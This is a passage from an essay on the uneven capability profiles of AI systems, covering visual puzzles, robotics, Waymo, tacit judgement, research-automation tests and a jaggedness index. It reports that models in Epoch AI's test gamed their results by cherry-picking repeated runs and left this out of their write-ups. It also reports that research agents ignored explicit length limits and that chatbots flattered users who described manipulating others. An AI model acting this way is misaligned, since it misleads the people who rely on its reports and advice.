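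In ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a table of results from late 2025, GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8%, but GPT-5 scored only 11.1% with its reasoning setting on high. A Qwen model scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its reasoning version. Written steps had made GPT-5 far better at multiplication, where each step can build on exact text. But if a model has misjudged the angle of a clock hand, more writing gives it more chances to abandon a reasonable first impression.

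synthsentience, in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, traces many of the mistakes to the gap between the hand and the numbers. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the label, but often get it wrong when the tip stops short, as an hour hand usually does. They would have to extend the line in their heads, so to speak. The same fault should affect speedometers and pressure gauges.

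A lack of training data probably matters too, since few captions give the time and advertisements tend to show watches set to ten past ten. IPTC (2026) describes a research group at the Technical University of Madrid that breaks clock reading into finding the hands, judging their directions and converting these to a time. Extra training on several thousand clock images helped the group's models with ordinary clocks, but much less with distorted faces or unusual hands. More examples can teach a model to read familiar clocks without teaching it to judge directions in general.

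### Falling balls

Epoch AI's *VPCT* (Visual Physics Comprehension Test) consists of 100 simple diagrams. Each shows a ball above some ramps, with three buckets at the bottom, and the test-taker must predict which bucket the ball will land in. Three volunteers got every one right. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% in late 2024, no better than guessing, and GPT-5 at 66% in August 2025. In 2026 Wizwand's *VPCT*, a page that collects results, listed a best accuracy of 96 on a ball-drop test of the same name. If that test uses the same diagrams, the gap between AI systems and people on it has almost closed.

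Models still have trouble with harder tests of this kind. FeedBagel's *BilliardPhys-Bench* (2026) summarises a test from May in which models predict collisions on a billiard table. The models did worse when they had to predict further ahead or the table had a more complicated shape. People can't do this perfectly either, so we can learn less from these failures than from the ones with ramps and buckets.

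In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as speed as numbers rather than choose a category. The test has more than 3,300 pairs of videos and questions. They found that models relied more on facts remembered from training than on the video. Such a model might give a toy car the speed of a real one. Its answers will look sensible as long as the objects behave normally, so testing with ordinary videos will tend to hide the problem.

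### Catching up with children

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual puzzles of the kind found in children's activity books. The tasks include solving mazes, spotting the odd one out, counting stacked blocks and following tangled lines. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On a 20-puzzle version, most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

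In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described each line's route in words ("It curves down and forms the outermost path"), swapped two lines where they crossed and matched two items to the wrong bins. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the model having to turn each curve into a description, because no description of reasonable length captures the exact curve. A person can follow the line by eye. The models did best on patterns that follow definite rules, such as rotating a shape by a fixed amount at each step. They did worst at counting blocks when some were hidden, where the top score was 20.5%.

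Language can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also gave 280 of the puzzles to three models that produce images, which could draw the route instead of describing it. The best model got 18.3% right, and all three failed every maze. The scores aren't directly comparable, since drawing a correct answer is a different task from naming one. But if language were the only obstacle, drawing should have helped most with mazes.

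By August, a much smaller model had nearly caught up with the adults. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported these results for Qwen3.8-27B and its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B:

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 28.9% | 65.7% |
| BabyVision, with a code interpreter | – | 85.6% |
| RealWorldQA, questions about everyday photographs | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| ERQA, questions about scenes a robot might face | 62.5% | 65.5% |

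The two models are the same size and belong to a series built on the same basic design, so the 37-point jump must have come mainly from training. The design is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the earlier failures. The small gains on the other two tests suggest that Qwen3.8 had been trained on puzzles like BabyVision's, which have definite answers and suit reinforcement learning, and that this training didn't carry over very far.

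The code interpreter adds another 20 points because a model can write a program to crop and enlarge part of an image or count pixels of a given colour. This uses a formal method to compensate for a perceptual weakness. It also means that the image contains the information the model needs, but the model can't perceive all of it without the tool.

Developers' choices also affect how well models perform on visual tasks. In the same table, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 91.3% on graduate-level science questions but only 12.6% on BabyVision. Anthropic sells its models largely to programmers, who seldom ask for help with tasks like solving a maze.

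### ARC-AGI

People often cite the ARC-AGI tests as evidence about visual reasoning. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to reflect a shape or to fill in every enclosed area. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks of the first version scored 97% and 98%. At least two members of the public solved each task in the second version. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on that version.

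The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. About two months later, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by ddxgz, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, against a human baseline of 100%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% that summer, and ARC Prize's *Results* shows that the gap had closed by November.

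| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

The result in the last row, for a smaller model from Thinking Machines, suggests that solving puzzles and exploring an unfamiliar game are quite separate skills. Memory also affects scores a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning.

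But these results are weak evidence of how well models see. Models normally receive the grids as lists of numbers that give every square an exact position and colour, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as isolating abstract reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, where most people would just see that the shape had flipped over. On ARC-AGI, models reach human scores largely by formal reasoning, on puzzles that people solve by looking.

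### Where machines perceive better than people

Machines have been good at some kinds of perception for years. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported that Microsoft's system got 5.8% of words wrong in recorded telephone calls, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. The claim of parity was a little early, because IBM then measured an error rate of 5.1% for careful transcribers, but Microsoft reached that rate in 2017.

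Machines are also better than nearly everyone at working out where a photograph was taken. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on street-level photographs from 100,000 places. The network named the right country for 92% of new locations, and 40% of its guesses were within 25 kilometres. It also beat Trevor Rainbolt, one of the best-known players of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, in all six of their games.

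Weather forecasting lets us compare formal calculation directly with learned patterns. A traditional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, which is the sort of work computers supposedly do best. Google DeepMind instead trained a neural network on decades of past weather and records of thousands of tropical cyclones. Its three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026).

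In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) compared the network with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September. The network's forecasts of storms' paths five days ahead were up to 30% better, and its forecasts of their strength were about as good. Physics still plays a part, because physical models fill the gaps between observations in the records of past weather. But the network doesn't calculate the physics step by step. If formal calculation were the machine's natural strength in every field, the older models, which do, should have been hard to beat.

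Speech, street photographs and weather all come with plenty of examples and known answers, as ImageNet did. Telling which lines cross is a far simpler task, but hardly anyone had collected millions of examples of it until tests showed that AI systems did it badly.

### From camera to motor

A robot policy is the program that decides how a robot moves. Many recent ones are vision-language models with one addition, which is that they output movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, shows the idea most simply. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", it goes through these steps:

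1. The model turns the image and the instruction into tokens, as any vision-language model does.
2. It writes eight whole numbers. Three say how far to move the hand in each direction, three say how to turn it, one sets the gripper, and one says whether the task is finished.
3. Ordinary control software converts these into commands for the motors in each joint.
4. The camera takes a new image and the cycle repeats, between one and five times a second.

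Each number has 256 possible values. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, the values are about 0.8 millimetres apart. A few steps a second is too slow for folding a shirt, so the company Physical Intelligence designed its model π0 to produce 50 movements at once. The model starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth motion, and it can send 50 commands a second.

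The network learns mainly by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control while software records the images and commands, and the network then learns to predict the commands from the images. The same kind of network can thus write a proof or move an arm, and the main difference between the two tasks is the supply of examples.

### The data gap

In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That is about 12.6 trillion words, read at 240 words a minute without sleep. In November 2025, Generalist AI announced that it had collected an unusually large dataset of 270,000 hours of robot handling. That is about 31 years of data, so reading the text would take about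 3,000 times as long.

Hours of reading and hours of movement aren't really comparable. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model. Video holds plenty of data by that measure, but a video of someone folding a towel doesn't record how hard they gripped it or which commands would make a robot's hand do the same.

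Simulation can replace real data for some skills. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of four-legged robots on one GPU. The policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and then worked on a real robot. Walking meets all of Karpathy's conditions for practice, because a simulated robot that falls can start again at once and the program can easily detect the fall. Robots learned to walk before they learned to fold clothes, partly because simulators model cloth poorly. On the evolutionary account, walking should be one of the hardest skills for engineers to match, because it is ancient, while folding clothes is recent.

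More data has clearly helped robots work in unfamiliar places. *Robot Utility Models* (Etukuru, Naka and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as opening drawers and picking up bags. In new homes with new objects, the robot succeeded 74.4% of the time. The rate rose to 90% when a vision-language model checked the result and had the robot retry after a failure. RT-2 had succeeded 62% of the time with unfamiliar objects and settings, and its predecessor 32%.

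Those were single short tasks. In *π0.5*, Physical Intelligence (2025) had a robot clean kitchens and bedrooms in new homes, jobs that took several minutes and many movements. After training in about 100 other homes, the robot's policy did roughly as well as one trained in the test homes. This is strong evidence that robots struggle in unfamiliar rooms mainly because they lack training data. Later that year, the company trained a newer model on its own successes and failures, which roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

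### Hands, falls and broken glasses

More data won't solve every problem in robotics. If a robot clearing a table of 30 objects handles each one correctly 97% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 40% of the time. A model writing a proof can tolerate a higher error rate, because it can retry any step that the proof checker Lean rejects. A robot can retry after some mistakes, such as missing a drawer handle, but it can't undo dropping a wine glass.

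Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots need a sense of touch to become dexterous. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, while many robots have simple grippers that feel little or nothing. In an experiment he describes, a woman lights a match in about seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and takes roughly four times as long, although her eyes and brain are working normally. If Brooks is right, video alone cannot teach a robot to handle small objects well, because it doesn't record what the hand feels. Results from Generalist and Physical Intelligence suggest that robots can do more with cameras than he expects, but neither company has shown a robot that comes close to human skill at fiddly work.

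Brooks also worries about falls. A tall robot stores a lot of energy in keeping its balance, and he advises people to stay at least three metres away from a walking one. Robots also have problems that language models don't, such as overheating motors, worn cables and drained batteries. A better control policy can only partly make up for these problems of physical reliability.

### Waymo

Goldberg proposes addressing the data gap by using conventional engineering to build robots good enough to do paid work, then learning from the data they collect. His leading example is Waymo. Its cars combine learned perception with detailed maps, laser scanners and radar, and have been gathering data on public roads since 2009, when the project belonged to Google.

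Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes involving injury than comparable human drivers would have been. Waymo did the comparison itself and had to estimate how often people would have crashed over the same miles, but only an enormous error in that estimate would reverse the result. There are too few miles for a reliable comparison of deaths, because American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or only about three in 270 million.

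On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Several cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops reported at the end of the month that the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

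Both records can be accurate. The cars are very good at avoiding the mistakes that cause most crashes, because their sensors cover every direction and they don't get tired, drunk or distracted. The freeway failures happened in rare situations, so even 270 million miles of driving provide few examples of them. The sensors could presumably detect a line of patrol cars, but a human driver would also know what the line was for, even without having practised stopping behind one.

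## Tacit judgement

A driver can explain why she stopped behind a line of patrol cars, but she would have more trouble explaining how she knows that the car ahead is about to pull out. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example when he wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He thought no amount of studying the theory of cars could replace a driver's skill.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the MIT economist David Autor used this idea to explain which jobs computers had not taken over. He pointed out that a programmer has to spell out every step of a task, so computers took over work that people could describe step by step, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work, much of which paid middling wages. They did much less to replace managers and doctors, who rely on judgement, or cleaners and care workers, who rely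 on seeing, moving and getting on with people. This helped explain why employment had grown at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrunk in the middle.

Autor thought that machines still faced immense difficulties with work that needs common sense or creativity, but he also described a way around Polanyi's paradox. He wrote that computer scientists were building machines that learn from human examples, "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand". The paradox is a problem for anyone who has to write rules, but a neural network can learn from an expert's decisions even if the expert can't explain them.

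### How AlphaGo learned which moves look right

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, trying to surround territory. Strong players often choose a move because its shape looks good, and can't explain the choice much further. Exhaustive search is hopeless because a typical position has about 250 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead for each side means examining 250⁸ lines of play, more than 20 million times as many as in chess. Dreyfus had expected computers to make little progress in the game.

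Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo used a neural network to propose moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they trained it:

1. They took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games that strong players had played online.
2. For each position, the network gave every point on the board a probability. Training adjusted the weights to make the move that the human had actually played more likely.
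3. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training reinforced the winner's moves.

The network received each position and some simple facts about it, such as the number of empty points next to each group of stones, but no explanation of why any move was good. After the second step, it correctly predicted 57% of human moves in games it hadn't seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. After the third step, it won 80% of its games against the version trained only on human games.

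AlphaGo played better when its weaker network, trained on human games, proposed the moves than when its stronger network did. The researchers suspected that people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single one. The program then searched ahead from the proposed moves, and a separate network estimated who was winning. Similarly, Dreyfus's chess player noticed the undefended rook before counting out the moves.

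In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Some professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake.

So a network can acquire tacit judgement, at least when conditions are ideal. Every game of Go has an undisputed winner, the whole position is visible, and a computer can play millions of games. Most workplace judgement has none of these advantages.

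### Judging feelings

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five tests that psychologists use on people. One question describes a man whose colleague has stolen his idea and is being praised for it. The test-taker chooses the most effective response from a short list, which includes talking to the manager and stealing an idea in return. The models averaged 81%, while people in earlier studies had averaged 56%. ChatGPT also wrote new questions for all five tests. When 467 people took the old and new versions, the two were about equally hard.

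These tests leave out much of what makes someone good with people. The test-taker reads that the man has lost the credit for his idea, but in an office someone would first have to notice that he had gone quiet. The test-taker also doesn't see a face or hear a voice, or have to work with the colleague afterwards. Whoever writes the answer key has to put the right response into words, so such a test will tend to miss the part of the skill that Polanyi had in mind.

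Models seem to give worse advice in conversation than their test scores would suggest. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people responding to the same personal situations. The models approved of the user's behaviour about 50% more often than the people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in the study still rated the flattering answers as better.

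This suggests that the models did learn a social skill from feedback, but they learned to flatter people instead of advising them well. Developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people like to hear that they were right. Newer models may flatter less, but it is still easier to record a user's approval than to tell at the time whether the advice was good.

### Professional judgement

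A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse may never write down what she noticed. But she will probably check on the patient more often, sometimes in the middle of the night, and the hospital's records will show those checks. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) tested a program that learns from such signs of concern in the records. The trial covered 74 hospital units and more than 60,000 stays. In units where staff could see the program's warnings, patients' risk of dying was about 36% lower than in units giving usual care.

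This is a nearly pure example of Autor's way around the paradox, because the program picks up the nurses' hunches without anyone explaining them. It would presumably stop working without the nurses.

Models can now diagnose cases without starting from a doctor's hunch. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those who had only the usual reference works. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%, so the doctors who could consult it would have done better if they had deferred to it more.

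Written cases help a model because a doctor has already decided which facts to include. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) removed some of this help by using the real records of several dozen emergency patients. With only the information available when the patient arrived, OpenAI's o1 named the right diagnosis, or something very close, about two-thirds of the time. Two experienced doctors who read the same records did so about half the time, though they might have done better if they had seen the patients.

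Forecasting also takes judgement, but forecasts can eventually be checked against events. ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. Its measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around late 2026.

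The evidence from office work is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) collected tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or writing a nursing care plan, from experienced people in 44 occupations. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. At first, they judged the best model's work to be as good or better 47.6% of the time. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%.

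In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The six included the two models in the title, which lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Going by the trend above, these leading models of late 2026 should be excellent employees.

The two results measure different things. A model can beat a hired expert on most tasks and still fall short of an employer's standard if its failures are bad enough. A GDPval task also comes with full instructions and the necessary files, whereas much of an ordinary job is knowing what the boss wants without being told.

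### Taste in art and research

AI systems can easily please ordinary readers. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed people poems by famous poets and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers correctly identified the author as human or machine only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and they tended to like the imitations more. The imitations were simpler and so probably easier to enjoy on a quick reading, which makes the result better evidence about the readers' taste than about the model's.

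*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares human and AI imitations of well-known authors. Readers with postgraduate training in writing strongly preferred the human imitations when the model had only instructions and a few examples. They preferred the model's after it had trained on an author's complete works. No one can fully state the rules of a novelist's style. The model got better at imitating it by training on more of the novels, although imitating a good style is easier than creating one.

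Research taste means knowing which questions and results are worth pursuing. It has attracted more study than taste in poetry because AI companies want to automate their own research. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes roughly that division of work at the company. Its system can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. That people still make these decisions is weak evidence about what the system could do, since a company has good reasons to keep people in charge anyway.

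*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a more direct test from Epoch AI, in which two models were asked to invent a new way to train language models. The benchmark was a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its technique made training much slower, and accounting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen (2026) puts Claude Fable 5's gain at only 2% in the full report.

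Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so a useless method can appear to work. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its repeats at all in its own.

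Part of the difficulty for the models was getting a good idea to work and having the judgement to persist with it. Two newer models had probably read the human paper during training, but knowing the right idea didn't solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to build it and gave up after several bad results.

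Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, set a less well-defined task. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for each paper's main question, then gave each question to an AI agent with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The agents did all the engineering and each wrote a paper. The original researchers reviewed the papers and clearly rejected both.

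The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never really changed direction afterwards. Both agents stopped with over half of their AI model budget unspent.

A lack of tacit knowledge probably doesn't explain all of this. The agents used AI reviewers to criticise their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later did, but the agents responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit limits on the paper's length.

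Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and because they had spent months on the same question, they may have preferred their own approach. The team, which includes Narayanan, is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and it discusses how this view could have affected the study. Its members also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck.

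METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared progress on checkable tasks with progress on tasks that are hard to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models have about an even chance of completing checkable tasks that would take a skilled person several working days. On coding and optimisation, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

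That improvement starts from a low level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a design can be competent even if nobody needs it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

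METR's evaluations of individual models show a similar split. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, METR (2026) had found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

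### Why some kinds of judgement lag

The tasks below all depend on skills whose rules experts can't state, yet machines' results on them are very different. This counts against the simplest explanation for why machines are bad at judgement, which is that judgement is tacit. If that were the reason, machines should do badly on all of these tasks.

| Task | Can models practise cheaply? | Do they get the context they need? | Is there a clear way to score the result? | AI compared with experts |
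|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing moves in Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ahead |
| Diagnosing written cases | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Ahead |
| Epoch AI's training-method test | No | Yes | Yes | Far behind |
| Open-ended research papers | No | Partly | No | Behind |
| Designing evaluations for METR | No | Partly | No | Behind, but improving |

All five tasks rely on tacit judgement, so tacitness can't explain why the results differ. The column about practice matches the results best. Five hand-picked tasks don't prove much, but other evidence supports the same conclusion.

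Slow feedback limits how much practice a model can get. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts at short problems. If each attempt took 3,000 GPU-hours, as in Epoch AI's test, the same number would take a million GPUs almost two years. A clear score therefore isn't enough for a model to learn this way. Epoch AI could measure exactly how well each method worked, but no company could let a model try millions of such projects.

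*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas had worked better. It used experiments that other people had already finished, which avoided waiting for new results. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. A model trained on several thousand earlier pairs, and able to look up related papers, got 64.4% right on a set of language-processing ideas, compared with 48.9% for human experts. At least this part of research taste can be learned quickly when the results already exist. It is a narrow part, because somebody had already thought of both ideas and considered them worth testing.

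Missing context explains more of the trouble with office work. When OpenAI removed some of the background from its GDPval instructions, GPT-5 did worse. In a November follow-up, OpenAI found that its agents did less well on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original, more checkable tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports an estimate by the writer Ramez Naam of how long a real task can be before agents succeed less than 80% of the time. His estimate for OpenAI was about 16 minutes, while METR's chart would imply a figure 41 times higher, or roughly eleven hours. Real tasks differ from test tasks in many ways, so missing context can't account for the whole gap. But it may well explain why METR's staff had no use for the evaluations, since the staff know what they have already tried and what they plan to study next.

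OpenAI's results also don't divide neatly into formal work and judgement. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching a long process for signs of trouble, a little as the nurse does. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The coding tasks may have been harder, but anyone who expects machines to be good at formal work would have predicted the opposite.

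The effect of memory is harder to assess. A new employee who misjudges what the boss wants will usually do better next time, but a language model's weights don't change between tasks, so it starts each one with the same habits unless software gives it notes from the last. GPT-6 Astra scored much better on ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved its earlier reasoning, which shows that memory can matter a lot within a task. None of the research tests compared agents with and without months of experience in a job, so they can't show how much the lack of experience contributed.

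Disagreement among graders makes judgement harder to measure and to train. Two experts who graded the same GDPval work agreed only 71% of the time. Philosophical arguments may have no answer key except people's opinions. METR's (2026) evaluation of Opus 5.5, for example, used conceptual arguments that people had rated. A model that disagrees with the ratings might be wrong, or it might have noticed something the raters missed. Faisal quotes Matt Putz of METR as saying that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". But grader disagreement can't explain the result of Epoch AI's test, which was based on a measured score.

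Polanyi's paradox still applies in a weaker form. Language models learn mostly from text, which contains only what people could put into words. AlphaGo learned from the moves that players made, which captured their skill whether or not they could explain it, and the hospital program learned from what nurses did. Researchers leave far fewer records of their skill in use. A published paper describes the experiment that worked and rarely mentions that someone looked at a graph and decided to drop three others. Tacit skill is therefore hard for a language model to learn when nobody has recorded people using it.

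More of those decisions now leave a record. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, and each time they tell an agent to stop one experiment and try another, they write down a judgement they would once have kept to themselves.

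## Measuring capability profiles

Two test scores are not enough to show that a model is better at mathematics than at seeing. If it gets 98% on a mathematics test and 66% on visual puzzles, the mathematics test may have been easier. Percentages from different tests have no common unit, so anyone who draws a capability profile has to choose a unit for comparing them.

AI systems are usually compared with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. Jaggedness is how unevenly a system performs across tasks relative to these baselines. People are uneven too, but a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth. Jaggedness therefore measures how much a system's capability profile differs from that of people, and it depends on which tasks and which people are chosen.

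### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn this idea into a formula. The group, from Google DeepMind, first expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores. If z goes beyond a chosen limit, such as 3 or −3, they replace it with the limit, so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't swamp the others. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the z-scores over all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

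J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

A J of 0 means that the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task. A system that is very bad at every task could therefore have a J of 0.

The worked example compares two Google models on the 2025 AIME, which has 15 questions, and on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the coloured-grid puzzles.

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
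|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, questions right | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = +1.99) | 14.25 (z = +2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = +0.47) |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index, J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, each z-score is about 1.50 away from the average of 0.49, so J is 1.50. The newer model has a J of 0.91, so its profile looks smoother.

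Two tasks are too few to establish whether Google's models are really getting smoother. With only two, J is always half the gap between the z-scores, so the trend rests on a single comparison. Both tests also have a maximum score. A perfect AIME score gives a z of 2.50 and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score gives 1.57, so a model that got everything right would have a J of 0.47, however uneven its abilities were beyond these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score could rise by only 0.51 in mathematics but by 2.59 on the puzzles, so J was likely to fall as the models improved.

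Adding a third task could reverse the trend. If both models were 3 standard deviations below people at reading oddly designed clocks, J would rise from 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the newer model would look more jagged.

The choice of people for the human baseline matters as much. The mathematics baseline comes from students who had qualified for a difficult contest, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more general group. If adults averaged 0.5 correct answers on the AIME, with a standard deviation of 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics would be 12.7. The formula would cut that to 3, and J would be 2.01 instead of 1.50. On the puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro beats the general group's average but would be far behind the two testers who solved nearly all the private tasks.

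Morris and colleagues use the numbers to illustrate the method and don't claim to have measured Gemini's jaggedness. They suggest choosing tasks to cover the abilities that psychologists distinguish, the practical skills that people use, or the jobs that customers give to AI systems. Each choice would produce a different profile. A formula can't remove this difficulty, which Narayanan raised about Moravec's paradox.

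### Ten abilities

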